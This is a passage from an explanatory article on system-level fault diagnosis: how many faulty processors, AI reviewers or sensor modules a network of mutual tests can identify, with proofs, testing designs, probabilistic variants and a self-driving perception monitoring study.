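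A related goal, *t/k-diagnosis*, allows at most k sound units among the suspects, however many faults there are. The gain can be large in machines where each processor tests only a few neighbours. One common design is the hypercube, which has 2ᵈ processors, each linked to d others. *t/k-Diagnosability of Regular Networks under the Comparison Model* (2024) gives a formula, first proved by Somani and colleagues, for the number of faults a hypercube can handle:

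t = (k + 1)d − (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 + 1

For d = 10, there are 1,024 processors, and exact identification works for up to 10 faults. Accepting one wrongly suspected processor raises this limit to 18, and accepting three raises it to 31. All three limits are far below 511, the most faults that 1,024 units could handle if every unit tested every other. In a machine like this, the small number of tests limits fault tolerance much more than the number of units does.

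### Detecting more faults than one can locate

Under all of these goals, the collector can still label sound units as faulty when more than t units are faulty. *System level diagnosis* (Vaidya and Pradhan, 1991) addresses this problem for brief disturbances that corrupt many parts of a computer at once. In *safe diagnosis*, the collector locates the faulty units if there are at most t of them. If there are more than t but no more than a higher limit, u, it detects that something is wrong and can then try another method, or at least shut the system down safely. Vaidya and Pradhan report that this adds little overhead to ordinary diagnosis.

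If every unit tests every other, the argument with W gives a minimum of t + u + 1 units. With at least that many, a fault set of at most t units and another of at most u can't cover the whole system, so some unit is outside both, and its reports distinguish them. A situation with up to u faults therefore can't look like a different one with t or fewer. With fewer units, a group of t and a group of up to u can produce the same ambiguous syndrome as before. When u equals t, this result is the 2t + 1 theorem.

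With five units, the collector can therefore locate two faults with no extra detection, or locate one and detect up to three. Suppose it uses the second option, and A, B and C are faulty but pass each other and fail D and E. The smallest set of faulty units consistent with the results is D and E, which exceeds the limit of one, so the collector raises an alarm without identifying any unit as faulty. With t = 2, it would have wrongly identified D and E as faulty from the same results.

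The drawback is more frequent alarms. If each unit is independently faulty with probability 0.1, two or three are faulty 8.1 per cent of the time, and the collector then always raises an alarm without locating the faults. The benefit is that an undetected failure is possible only when four or five units are faulty, which happens 0.046 per cent of the time. For the collector that tries to locate two faults, the figure is 0.86 per cent. A team using the more cautious method would ask a person to look when its five AI reviewers split three to two, instead of siding with the three.

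## Who should test whom, and how many tests are needed

If every unit tests every other, 101 units need 10,100 tests. A processor can't do its normal work while it is testing another, and checking one AI reviewer may mean running it on many sample programs. A system can work with far fewer tests, but the number of faults it can tolerate then depends on who tests whom as well as on the number of units.

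### At least t testers for each unit

Preparata and colleagues proved that in a t-diagnosable system, every unit needs at least t testers. Suppose unit X has fewer than t testers, all of them faulty, and every other unit apart from X is sound. Even if X is faulty too, the system has at most t faulty units. The testers' reports on X could be anything, and X's own reports could be the same whether it is sound or faulty, because a faulty unit may report correctly. The collector could therefore receive the same syndrome in both cases and be unable to determine whether X is faulty.

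A system of n units therefore needs at least n × t tests. For 101 units with up to 50 faults, that is 5,050 tests, half as many as if every unit tested every other. The rule is also why a hypercube with ten links per processor can't identify more than ten faults exactly.

### Testing around a circle

Preparata and colleagues also found a design that needs only this minimum. The units are arranged in a circle, and each one tests the next t units. The design is t-diagnosable whenever n is at least 2t + 1.

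With five units and at most two faults (t = 2), A tests B and C, B tests C and D, C tests D and E, D tests E and A, and E tests A and B. That makes ten tests, instead of the 20 needed for every unit to test every other. In the earlier ring of five, the collector couldn't always determine whether B was faulty as well as A, because only A tested B. Now E tests B too. If A and B are faulty, C and D both report that E is sound, and E reports that A and B are faulty. If E were faulty, C and D would have to be faulty as well, which would make three faults. So E is sound and its reports are correct. A and B are therefore faulty, and the limit of two rules out any other faults.

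The general proof has two cases. In one, t units are faulty and they are all next to each other. The sound units then form an unbroken run of at least t + 1, in which each approves the next. The last unit in the run has at least t direct or indirect approvers, so it must be sound, and it tests all t faulty units.

In the other case, every run of faulty units is shorter than t. The sound unit just before such a run tests every unit in it and also the sound unit just after it. The approvals therefore form a loop through all the sound units. This loop contains more than t units, so the collector knows they are sound, and each faulty unit has a sound tester.

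The units don't have to test their immediate neighbours. With seven units and t = 3, each could test the units two, four and six places ahead. Any spacing works if it has no common factor with n, because the result is the same design with the units in a different order.

### When two units test each other

A t-diagnosable system must have at least 2t + 1 units and at least t testers for each unit, but these two conditions are not always enough. Suppose t is 1, A and B test each other, C and D test each other, and there are no other tests. This system meets both conditions because it has more than three units and each unit has one tester. But if C and D each report that the other is faulty, either could be the faulty one, and the results from A and B don't show which because A and B test neither of them.

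Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that the two conditions are enough if no two units test each other. This follows from a counting argument. Suppose two different fault sets, each with at most t units, fit the same syndrome. Let p be the number of units in both sets and d the number of disputed units, which are in only one set. Then d is at most 2(t − p).

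- No unit outside both sets can test a disputed unit, because its report would rule out one of the sets.
- Each disputed unit has at least t testers. At most p of them are in both sets, so at least t − p are other disputed units.
- The disputed units must therefore run at least d(t − p) tests on one another.
- If no two units test each other, d units can run at most d(d − 1)/2 tests among themselves. That is less than d(t − p), because d − 1 is less than 2(t − p).

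The last two points contradict each other, so two such fault sets can't exist. This result covers the circular design, because two units could test each other only if the circle had 2t units or fewer.

Hakimi and Amin found a third condition for systems in which units may test each other. The condition, as stated in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), is that for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units together tests more than p units outside the group.

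To see why, suppose that a group of this size tests at most p outside units. The 2t − p units outside the group can form two different fault sets of t units each. Both sets contain the same p units, including all those that the group tests, and the remaining 2t − 2p are split equally between the sets. The group is sound under both fault sets, and every outside unit it tests is faulty under both, so its reports can't distinguish them. In the four-unit example, p is 0 and the group is A and B, which test no units outside the group.

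According to Antonante and colleagues, checking the third condition directly takes on the order of nᵗ⁺² steps. For 100 units and t = 10, that is about 10²⁴ steps. They apply the theory to self-driving cars, where separate software modules estimate the car's position or movement from satellite signals, laser scans and cameras. A test checks whether two modules' outputs are compatible, and the largest possible t measures how much redundancy the car has.

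### Finding faults one at a time

Sequential diagnosis, in which each round has to find only one faulty unit, needs far fewer tests. Preparata and colleagues give a design that uses n + 2t − 2 tests for n units and up to t faults. The units form a ring in which each tests the next, and 2t − 2 of them also test one chosen unit, A. For 14 units and up to six faults, this takes 14 + 10 = 24 tests, compared with 84 in the circular design.

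A has 11 testers in this example: the ten extra ones and the unit before it in the ring. The collector counts how many of them report A as faulty.

- **Seven or more:** if A were sound, all its accusers would be faulty, which exceeds the limit of six. A is faulty.
- **Five or fewer:** at least six testers approve A. If A were faulty, they would be faulty too, making at least seven. A is sound.
- **Exactly six:** if A is sound, its six accusers are faulty. If A is faulty, so are its five approvers. Either way, all six faults are among A and its testers, so the other two units are sound.

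In the last two cases, the collector starts from a unit it knows to be sound and follows the ring until it reaches an accusation. The accused unit is faulty. If there is no accusation, every unit is sound.

An engineer who replaces the faulty unit doesn't have to repeat all 24 tests. If the replacement works, it can test the next unit in the ring, and the collector can carry on from there. Removing six faults then takes at most six more tests, or 30 in total.

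The ring alone is enough if there are more units. Preparata and colleagues write t as 2m + λ, where λ is 0 if t is even and 1 if it is odd, and show that a single ring works if

n ≥ 1 + (m + 1)² + λ(m + 1)

| Most faults (t) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that suffice in a single ring | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Minimum for any system (2t + 1) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

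The square in the formula comes from cutting the ring into pieces, each ending with an accused unit. Every piece contains at least one faulty unit, because either the accused unit or its accuser is faulty. If the accused unit is sound, everything else in its piece is faulty, because the accuser reported wrongly and the others approved the accuser directly or indirectly.

With 17 units and t = 6, if the longest piece has four units, there must be at least five pieces. If the last unit of the longest piece were sound, the other three units in it would be faulty, along with at least one in each of the other four pieces. That would make at least seven faulty units, more than the six allowed, so the last unit must be faulty. Other lengths for the longest piece also give at least seven. With 16 units, four pieces of four would give only six, and the argument would fail.

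The number of units a ring needs grows roughly with the square of t, so large rings tolerate only a small share of faults. By the formula, a ring of 100 units can handle 17 faults. *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* (Ahlswede and Aydinian, 2007) gives an algorithm for any connected network of N units in which linked units test each other. It handles at least 2√N − 3 faults, rounded up, which is also 17 for 100 units. No algorithm can guarantee more for every such network.

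A practical drawback of the 24-test design is that nearly half of its tests fall on one unit. Circular designs spread the tests evenly. According to *Sequentially t-diagnosable systems* (1995), the best circular design for sequential diagnosis of 21 units with up to ten faults needs 84 tests, not 126 as researchers had believed. Identifying all the faults at once takes 210 tests.

### Choosing each test from earlier results

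So far, the designer has fixed all the tests in advance. In *adaptive* testing, the collector uses earlier results to choose the next test. It runs tests until it can identify one sound unit, then uses that unit to test the others. *On Adaptive System Diagnosis* (Hakimi and Nakajima, 1984) credits the idea to Nakajima and shows that n + 2t − 2 adaptive tests are enough to find every faulty unit. With the same number of fixed tests, the design by Preparata and colleagues guarantees finding only one faulty unit.

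The minimum is lower still, at n + t − 1 tests. Yamada, Nomura and Ueno (*Optimal Adaptive Parallel Diagnosis for Arrays*, 2003) credit Blecher with proving in 1983 that this many tests are enough if any unit can test any other, and that no strategy can manage with fewer in the worst case. Wildon (*Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences*, 2009) reaches the same number with a simple strategy.

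The collector picks a candidate and has other units test it, one at a time. If t units pass the candidate, it is sound, because otherwise it and those t units would all be faulty, one more than the limit. If more units fail the candidate than pass it, the collector drops it. When this first happens, a units have failed it and a − 1 have passed it. If the candidate is sound, the a units that failed it are faulty, and if it is faulty, so are the a − 1 units that passed it. Either way, at least a of these 2a units are faulty, so the collector sets them all aside, lowers the limit by a, and starts again with a new candidate. Once it finds a sound unit, it uses that unit for all the remaining tests. The earlier results make some of these tests unnecessary.

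This strategy takes the most tests when the faulty units always report correctly. The collector saves one test each time it drops a sound candidate, which happens only if faulty units wrongly report sound ones as faulty.

The table compares the methods for 14 units with up to six faults.

| Method | Tests | What the collector is sure to find |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit tests every other | 182 | All faulty units |
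| Circular design | 84 | All faulty units |
| Ring with ten extra tests of one unit | 24 | At least one faulty unit, if there are any |
| Best adaptive strategy | 19 | All faulty units |

Adaptive testing saves more tests as systems grow. In a batch of 100 machines with at most 49 broken, it needs at most 148 tests, while the circular design needs 4,900.

Adaptive testing can be fast because units can run tests at the same time. Yamada and colleagues cite a result by Beigel, Hurwood and Kahale that ten rounds are enough to find all the faults, however many units there are, as long as most units are sound. The result applies to systems in which any unit can test any other but each takes part in only one test per round.

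### Keeping one unit from each pair

Another adaptive method finds a sound unit when t is unknown, provided more than half the units are sound. Queen's University's *Lab 4 Continued*, a programming exercise, describes it for computer chips. The method pairs the units and has the two members of each pair test each other. If each passes the other, it keeps one of them. Otherwise it discards both. It then repeats the process with the units it kept.

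Suppose that A to E are sound and F, G and H are faulty. The first four pairs might be these:

| Pair | Results | Units kept |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Each approves the other | A |
| C and F | C accuses F | None |
| D and E | Each approves the other | D |
| G and H | Each approves the other | G |

The collector has wrongly accepted the results from G and H, but A, D and G still include more sound units than faulty ones. Sound units always keep their majority when the number of units is even. Each mixed pair contains one sound and one faulty unit, so the other pairs must include more all-sound pairs than all-faulty ones. Each all-sound pair leaves one unit, each all-faulty pair leaves at most one, and mixed pairs leave none.

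Three units remain, so the collector sets one aside and pairs the other two. It puts the third unit back only if it has kept an even number of units from the pairs, counting zero as even. If it sets D aside, G fails A's test and the collector discards both A and G. It has kept no units, so it puts D back, and D is sound. If it sets G aside, A and D pass each other's tests and the collector keeps A. It has kept one unit, which is an odd number, so it leaves G out, and A is sound.

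The rule works because an odd number of units can't be evenly split between sound and faulty. If the unpaired unit is sound, the units kept from the pairs include at least as many sound ones as faulty ones. They can be tied only if their number is even, and then putting the unpaired unit back breaks the tie. If the unpaired unit is faulty, most of the units kept from the pairs are sound. When the number kept is even, the sound units outnumber the faulty ones by at least two, so they are still the majority after the faulty unit is put back.

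The example takes eight tests in the first round and two in the second. The sound unit can then test the other seven, for a total of 17 tests instead of 56. *Adaptive Fault Diagnosis using Self-Referential Reasoning* (Cowen, 2014) uses a version with only one test per pair, which keeps the tested unit if it passes. This version needs at most seven tests to find a reliable unit among eight.

### Classifying almost every unit

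The pairing method requires any two units to be able to test each other. In a large network, each unit may be able to test only a few others. Since each unit needs at least t testers, the collector then can't find every fault when faults are common. Alon and colleagues showed that it can still classify almost every unit if the network is an *expander*, which roughly means that removing a few units can't cut off a large part of the network.

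The definition uses a small number δ, below 1/8. Any group of up to 2δn units must have more neighbours outside the group than it has members, and at least one link must join any group of δn units to any separate group of n/4. If linked units test each other and sound units outnumber faulty ones, even by one, the collector can classify all but a fraction δ of the units with certainty. The number of links each unit needs depends on δ but not on n. In a system of a million units with 499,999 faulty, each unit would need 499,999 testers for a complete diagnosis, but a fixed number of testers per unit is enough to classify 99 per cent of the units.

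The proof uses approval groups. Two large sets of sound units can't be separate groups, because at least one link joins them and the units on that link approve each other. So all but δn of the sound units are in one group. If sound units exceed half of the total by more than δn, this group contains more than half of all units and must be sound. With a smaller majority, a group of faulty units might be about as large. But the two groups accuse each other, and because of their links to the rest of the network, only one of them can belong to a sound majority that fits all the reports.

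Testing can fail in a badly connected network even when very few units are faulty. Take a ring of a million units in which neighbours test each other, and suppose that every thousandth unit is faulty. These 1,000 units divide the ring into 1,000 stretches of 999 units each. Suppose that one whole stretch is faulty too, which makes 1,999 faulty units, or 0.2 per cent. The dividing units report all their neighbours as faulty. Within each stretch, including the faulty one, neighbours report each other as sound, and the units at the ends report the dividing units as faulty. All the stretches produce the same results, so any of them could be the faulty one, and the collector can't be sure that any particular unit is sound.

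The collector can tell that the dividing units are faulty, because if one were sound, both stretches next to it would be faulty and the number of faulty units would exceed 1,999. An engineer who replaced all the dividing units with sound ones could then find the faulty stretch. If nobody can replace units, the collector can't make use of any of the 998,001 sound units.

Alon and colleagues prove that if removing a fraction ε of the units breaks a network into pieces that each contain at most a fraction ε of the units, then a faulty share of 2ε can make it impossible to identify any sound unit. Grids and all other networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing links are vulnerable in this way, and the faulty share needed shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

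### How many faults can hide every sound unit

Most real networks are neither expanders nor simple rings, and they weren't designed for mutual testing. Jin and colleagues therefore define a critical number m(G) for any network G, which is the smallest number of faulty units that can prevent the collector from identifying even one sound unit. In a star, where a hub exchanges tests with at least four outer units, m(G) is only 2, because a faulty hub and one faulty outer unit are enough. If 100 units all test one another, m(G) is 50.

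The critical number depends on how easily the network breaks up. To hide the sound units, an attacker can take over enough units to split the network into pieces of at most k units, and then take over one piece, as in the ring of a million. Jin and colleagues prove that the smallest such attack uses at most twice as many units as the best possible attack. For the ring, m(G) is therefore between 1,000 and 1,999.

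The linear-time method described earlier, which sets aside pairs containing an accusation, always finds a sound unit if at most m(G)/2 units are faulty. The collector doesn't need to know m(G) or the number of faults. Jin and colleagues conjecture that finding a sound unit is NP-hard when the number of faults is between m(G)/2 and m(G).

The attacker has a harder problem. Under a standard but unproved conjecture, it is NP-hard to find a set of units that hides every sound one and is within a constant factor of the smallest possible size, whatever the constant. This protection is limited because a fast algorithm can get within a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, and in a ring or a star the weak points are obvious.

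Jin and colleagues accept that corruption is common in real networks and that it is often hard to identify even one honest body. They suggest several reasons why real audits fall short of their model:

- Honest auditors may be unable to judge their neighbours accurately.
- The central agency may itself be corrupt, or may not receive every report.
- Corrupt bodies may not be in the minority.
- The network may have a very low critical number, for example because a few powerful institutions audit only one another and no one outside can audit them.

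They tentatively recommend a transparent central agency, substantial spending to keep it honest, and a network in which every important body has more than a few auditors.

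## Other assumptions about how testers fail

The limits so far assume that a sound tester is always right and that a faulty one may report anything. But some faulty testers fail in more predictable ways, and real tests sometimes miss faults or raise false alarms. Depending on which assumption changes, the same system may tolerate nearly twice as many faulty units, or none.

### Faulty testers that still catch faulty units

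Barsi, Grandoni and Maestrini proposed the best-known variant in 1976. It changes only the last row of the basic table, so that a faulty tester always reports a faulty unit as faulty. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *A Local Diagnosis Algorithm for Hypercube-like Networks under the BGM Diagnosis Model*, explain why this may be reasonable for processors. A thorough test applies a long series of inputs and checks each response against the expected one. If the tested processor is faulty, at least one response will probably not match, even when the tester is faulty too.

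Under this rule, neither kind of tester ever approves a faulty unit, so every approval is correct. An accusation still shows only that the tester, the tested unit or both are faulty.

Suppose again that, of the five units, A, B and C are faulty and D and E are sound. In the basic model, A, B and C could approve one another and pass for the sound majority. Under this assumption, they have to accuse one another, and D and E accuse them too, so no unit approves them. D and E approve each other. The collector can therefore identify the faulty units by listing those that no unit approves, and it doesn't need to know t as long as at least two units are sound.

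*A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis* (Duarte, Ziwich and Albini, 2011) gives the limit as n − 2 faulty units, so n must be at least t + 2. A hundred units that all test one another can therefore tolerate 98 faulty ones instead of 49, but not 99. With 99, the faulty units would fail every test, whether the tester was sound or faulty, and the sound unit might fail every test too. Every result would then be 1, so the results couldn't show which unit was sound.

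The gain disappears if there are few tests, because each unit needs at least t testers, as in the basic model. For example, a hypercube with ten links per processor is still limited to ten faults.

Diagnosis does become quicker, however. Suppose the collector wants to know whether X is faulty, and X has t testers, each with its own separate tester. X's testers are tested first. If any of them is approved, it is sound, and its report on X settles the question. If none is approved, each of the t pairs of testers contains at least one faulty unit. That accounts for all the faults the limit allows, so X is sound. Lin and colleagues use this argument to show that three rounds of testing can diagnose any processor in a hypercube or a similar network, if there are no more faults than links per processor.

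The assumption may not hold for AI reviewers, which can approve one another when they share a blind spot.

### Which mistakes make a majority necessary

A faulty tester may always pass sound units, always accuse them, or respond unpredictably. The same three options apply to its response to faulty units, which gives nine possible rules. In *System-Level Hybrid Fault Diagnosability with General Test Invalidation*, Nikolova (1991) works out how many units each rule requires if every unit tests every other.

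| Faulty tester's report on a sound unit | Faulty tester's report on a faulty unit | Units needed for t faults | Most faults among five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2t + 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 2t + 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 2t + 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2t + 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | t + 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | t + 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | t + 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | t + 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | t | 5 |

Sound units must be a majority only if faulty testers can make both kinds of mistake, accusing sound units and approving faulty ones. If faulty testers never approve a faulty unit, two sound units are enough. If they never accuse a sound unit, one is enough, because every accusation is true and the sound unit accuses all the faulty ones.

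Testers that are always wrong are as hard to handle as unpredictable ones. In the earlier proof that 2t units are too few, every report from the faulty group was wrong, so that proof also applies here.

By contrast, a tester that approves everything does little harm to the diagnosis. If all faulty AI reviewers approved everything, any accusation would have to come from a sound reviewer and would therefore be true. Diagnosis is harder when faulty reviewers also reject good work, because an accusation may then be false.

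### Comparing outputs instead of running tests

A test requires a tester that can identify the right response. In 1980, Malek proposed a simpler arrangement in which several units perform the same task and the collector compares their outputs. The collector needs only a way to check whether two outputs match, so it doesn't need a test program.

Malek assumed that two sound units always produce the same output and that a faulty unit's output matches no other unit's. With two units, a mismatch shows that at least one is faulty but not which, as when two units test each other and both fail. With three units, if two outputs match, both of those units are sound, and the third is faulty if its output differs. A match proves that the units are sound, just as a passed test proves that the tested unit is sound in the model of Barsi and colleagues, and the limit is the same, n − 2 faulty units.

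In 1981, Chwa and Hakimi changed one assumption by allowing two faulty units to give the same wrong output. Matching outputs alone therefore no longer show whether a group of units is all sound or all faulty. The model also requires that fewer than half the units be faulty.

Whether faulty units match depends partly on the task. Duarte and colleagues describe a model from 1987 by Dahbura, Sabnani and King, in which a task has m possible wrong outputs. Suppose a faulty unit still gives the correct output with probability c, and otherwise gives each wrong output equally often. Two faulty units then match with probability

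c² + (1 − c)²/m

The first term covers matches on the correct output, and the second covers matches on a wrong one. If m is very large, two units almost never match on a wrong output. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two units that are both wrong always match. Malek's assumption therefore can't hold for reviewers that only report "pass" or "fail".

The number of possible wrong answers has a large effect on a three-way vote. Suppose each of three units is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least two are wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases, and on a yes-or-no question the vote is then always wrong. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, two units agree on a wrong one in only about 0.3 per cent of cases. In the other 2.5 per cent, all three outputs differ, so the collector can detect that something has failed.

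Fuhrman and Nussbaumer's 1996 model falls between these two. It assumes that at most f₁ units are faulty and that at most f₂ of them give the same wrong output. If the collector compares every pair, it needs f₁ + f₂ + 1 units. At least f₂ + 1 of those are sound and give matching outputs, while at most f₂ units can give the same wrong output. With one unit fewer, a group giving the same wrong output could be as large as the sound group. Seven units can therefore tolerate four faulty ones, which is more than half, if no more than two of the four ever agree. Setting f₂ to 1 gives Malek's limit, and setting it equal to f₁ gives the familiar 2t + 1. So in a panel of AI models, the number that make the same mistake can matter as much as the total number that make mistakes.

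All of this assumes that the comparisons can be trusted. In 1981, Maeng and Malek considered units that compare one another's outputs, so that a faulty unit may report the wrong result. They kept the assumption that faulty outputs never match, but the number of units required still goes back up to 2t + 1 for two or more faults. For one fault, even three units are too few. If A is faulty, B finds that A and C differ, C finds that A and B differ, and A may claim that B and C differ. All three reports are then mismatches, so any unit could be faulty.

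A program can reliably compare two numbers, but comparing two essays, or two programs written in different ways, usually takes judgement. If an AI does the judging, it is one more unit that can fail. Essay and programming tasks also break the assumption that two sound units always give the same output.

### Faults that come and go

A loose connection may cause an error in one test and none in the next. A unit with such an *intermittent* fault can pass a sound unit's test, which the basic model doesn't allow.

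Suppose A and B are sound, C has an intermittent fault, and at most one unit is faulty. In one round, B's test detects the fault and A's doesn't, so B reports C as faulty and every other result is 0. No permanent fault in a single unit could produce this syndrome. If C were permanently faulty, A would also have reported it. If A or B were permanently faulty, a sound unit would have reported that fault, but none did.

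Mallela and Masson's remedy is to repeat the tests and combine the results. According to Nikolova, the combined result is 1 if the tester reported the unit faulty in any round, and 0 otherwise. The collector keeps gathering rounds until a set of at most t permanent faults could explain the combined results, and then diagnoses as usual. In the example, it waits until A has also found C faulty.

Nikolova shows that if every unit tests every other, intermittent faults don't reduce the number of faulty units the system can handle. Handling t faulty units still takes at least 2t + 1 units in the basic model and t + 2 in that of Barsi and colleagues. The diagnosis also never labels a sound unit faulty. For the basic model, this follows from the earlier argument with W. Suppose the combined results fit a fault set F of at most t units, but F includes a sound unit X. With 2t + 1 units, at least one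 sound unit, W, is outside F. F fits only if W accused X, but a sound unit never accuses another sound unit.

But the diagnosis may be incomplete, because if a faulty C passes all its tests in every round, its results are the same as a sound unit's. Repeating the tests makes this less likely, but how much less depends on how often the fault appears. A unit that fails half its tests has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten in a row. For a unit that fails one test in a hundred, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault. AI models are often closer to the second case, and the 300 tests help only if they include the kind of task on which the model fails.

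### Sound testers that make mistakes

Combining rounds in this way depends on sound testers never raising a false alarm, because each accusation is permanent. A single false alarm also spoiled the diagnosis in the earlier five-unit example, where no set of two or fewer faults fitted the results after A wrongly accused B.

*Probabilistic diagnosis* handles such mistakes by finding the most likely explanation. It needs estimates of how often units are faulty and how often sound and faulty testers are wrong. Suppose each of the five units is faulty with probability 0.1, a sound tester is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a faulty tester reports at random.

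If no sound unit makes a mistake, the test results give a probability of about 99 per cent that D and E are the faulty units. If A wrongly reports a sound unit as faulty, the collector has two plausible diagnoses. There is a probability of about 58 per cent that D and E are faulty and a sound unit has made a rare mistake, and about 42 per cent that A, B and C are all faulty and no sound unit has made a mistake. The most likely diagnosis is still right, but it is too uncertain to justify replacing a unit.

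A higher known error rate in the tests can make the diagnosis more certain. If sound testers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, one mistake is unsurprising, and the probability that D and E are the faulty units rises to about 85 per cent. These figures also assume that faulty testers report at random, which an attacker would be unlikely to do.

An intermittent fault and an imperfect test look much alike to the collector, since in both cases a sound tester approves a faulty unit. Blough, Sullivan and Masson (1992) therefore use one model for both in *Intermittent fault diagnosis in multiprocessor systems*. In their model, each processor is faulty with probability p, and a sound tester detects a faulty processor with probability q.

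### How many testers near-certainty takes

Guaranteeing a complete diagnosis with 100,000 faulty units requires at least 100,000 testers for each unit. Far fewer are enough if the faults are independent and the collector accepts a small risk.

Suppose again that each unit is faulty with probability 0.1, that sound testers are always right, and that the collector accepts the majority verdict of each unit's testers. It then misjudges a unit only if most of that unit's testers are faulty. With 1,000 units, 19 testers per unit keep the chance of any misjudgement below 1 per cent. With a million units, 31 are enough. Each extra pair of testers cuts the risk for a unit by a roughly constant factor, so the number of testers needed per unit grows with the logarithm of the number of units.

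If sound testers are also wrong in 5 per cent of their reports, each of the million units needs 45 testers. This assumes that the testers make mistakes independently, since adding more testers doesn't help if they all miss the same fault.

Researchers have studied how few testers each unit needs as n grows without limit. Thulasiraman and Su report two results that seem to conflict. Scheinerman's method identifies every unit correctly, with a probability approaching 1, if each unit is compared with slightly more than log n others. But Blough showed that correct diagnosis with high probability is impossible if the number of others testing each unit is only O(log n), that is, at most some fixed multiple of log n.

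Part of the conflict is about wording. Lee and Shin (1994) describe a result by Blough's group that requires α(n) × log n tests per processor, where α(n) grows without limit, however slowly. This can be described as "slightly more than log n", but it eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log n, so both statements could be true.

But the survey states the impossibility claim too strongly. *Distributed probabilistic fault diagnosis for multiprocessor systems* constructs systems with O(n log n) links, an average of O(log n) per unit, in which the probability of a correct diagnosis approaches 1. It also proves that with fewer than kn log n links, for a small constant k, the probability falls to 0. A large enough fixed multiple of log n links per unit is therefore sufficient in a well-designed system. Berman and Pelc show in *Reliable distributed diagnosis for multiprocessor systems with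 random faults* that the same order of links gives a success probability of at least 1 − 1/n, even when sound testers sometimes miss faults.

Too small a multiple fails because it leaves some units with only faulty testers. If each unit has k testers, this happens to about n × pᵏ units. With a million units, p = 0.1 and three testers each, the collector has no reliable report on about 1,000 units. The number drops below one only when k exceeds 6, which is the base-10 logarithm of a million.

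If sound testers are always right, the average number of tests per unit can grow more slowly than log n. *Efficient diagnosis of multiprocessor systems under probabilistic models* presents systems in which it is enough for the total number of tests to grow slightly faster than n. A shared panel illustrates why this is possible. Suppose the same nine units test one another and every other unit. If most of the nine are sound, a majority vote classifies every unit correctly in a system of any size. Because all units share the panel, there is only one chance of a bad set of testers, rather than a separate chance for each unit. With p = 0.1, the panel lacks a sound majority only 0.09 per cent of the time.

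The shortcut fails if sound testers miss faults at random. Each additional faulty unit is then another chance for the whole panel to miss a fault, so the number of tests per unit must again grow with log n. AI reviewers do miss faults, so a fixed panel would let more errors through as the volume of work increased, even if the panel stayed just as good.

### Checking what a self-driving car perceives

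In 2020, Antonante and colleagues applied these models directly to an AI system, self-driving software with 11 modules. Five modules read data from the sensors and a map, five turn the data into estimates of position or movement, and the last combines the estimates.

The modules differ in what they can check. For example, the module that estimates movement from camera images can report that an image is too dark to use, and the map reader can reject a satellite position that lies in water. Even with all these checks, the system is only 1-diagnosable under the basic model. It fails the third condition of Hakimi and Amin for t = 2 because one group of eight modules tests only one of the other three, and the condition requires every such group to test at least two.

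Comparing outputs over time adds more checks, since a car can't jump from one place to another in a hundredth of a second. Comparing the three fastest modules over three successive moments gives a 3-diagnosable system. But the limit of three faults counts each module at each moment as a separate unit, so one module that stays broken for all three moments reaches it.

The 2020 work included no experiments. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) reports experiments in a driving simulator, using the obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. Three of the four detection modules use lidar (laser scanning), camera and radar respectively, and the fourth merges their results. Each module's output can fail in three ways: it can miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there, misplace an obstacle by more than 2.5 metres, or put it in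 the wrong class.

Four modules form six pairs, and each pair undergoes three checks, for a total of 18. The checks compare the number of obstacles in the area both modules cover, then the positions of matching obstacles, then their classes. The number of failures the collector is guaranteed to identify depends on the assumptions about these checks.

| Assumption about a check | Failures the collector can always identify |
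|---|---|
| It fails whenever at least one of the failures it covers is present | Up to 5 |
| It may pass if all the failures it covers are present, as when two detectors miss the same obstacle | Up to 3 |
| It may pass whenever any failure is present | 0 |

The numbers count ways of failing, not modules. None of the three assumptions allows false alarms. Under the weakest, a car with a single failure could pass every check, just as a car with nothing wrong would, so no guarantee is possible. In their experiments, Antonante and colleagues used this assumption for the non-probabilistic monitor, which searches for the smallest set of failures that explains the failed checks.

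They designed ten difficult scenes, including a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck, an overturned lorry and two turkeys in the road, and varied the weather and the time of day. The monitor ran the checks every 0.3 seconds, which produced 1,650 snapshots. They used 165 of these for the final test. The simulator supplied the correct answers. The probabilistic monitor learned from the training snapshots how often each failure occurs and how reliable each check is.

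Two simple rules served as a comparison. One treats everything that a failed check covers as faulty. The other treats as faulty whichever of the two modules ranks lower in a fixed order of reliability: radar, merged output, lidar, camera.

| Method | Failures labelled correctly | Module failures labelled correctly | Correct on whether anything is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
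| Blame the less reliable module | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything the check covers | 84.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic monitor identified failures most accurately of these, but it beat a fixed ranking of the sensors by only about one percentage point, and the ranking did better on the modules themselves. With 165 test snapshots, differences this small may be due to chance. The accuracy is also high despite many misses, because most possible failures are absent at any given moment. Antonante and colleagues report that about 85 per cent of the failures the probabilistic monitor flagged were real, and that it found about 67 per cent of those that occurred.

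The probabilistic monitor was the worst of the four methods at detecting that something was wrong, because it sometimes treats a failed check as a false alarm. The other three raise an alarm as soon as one check fails. A car could sensibly use both approaches, slowing down after any failed check and using the probabilities to work out which sensor to distrust.

Antonante and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee to replace the limit t. If a monitor makes an average of h mistakes per snapshot on N labelled snapshots, and there are F possible failures, then with probability at least 1 − δ its long-run average is at most

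h + F × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

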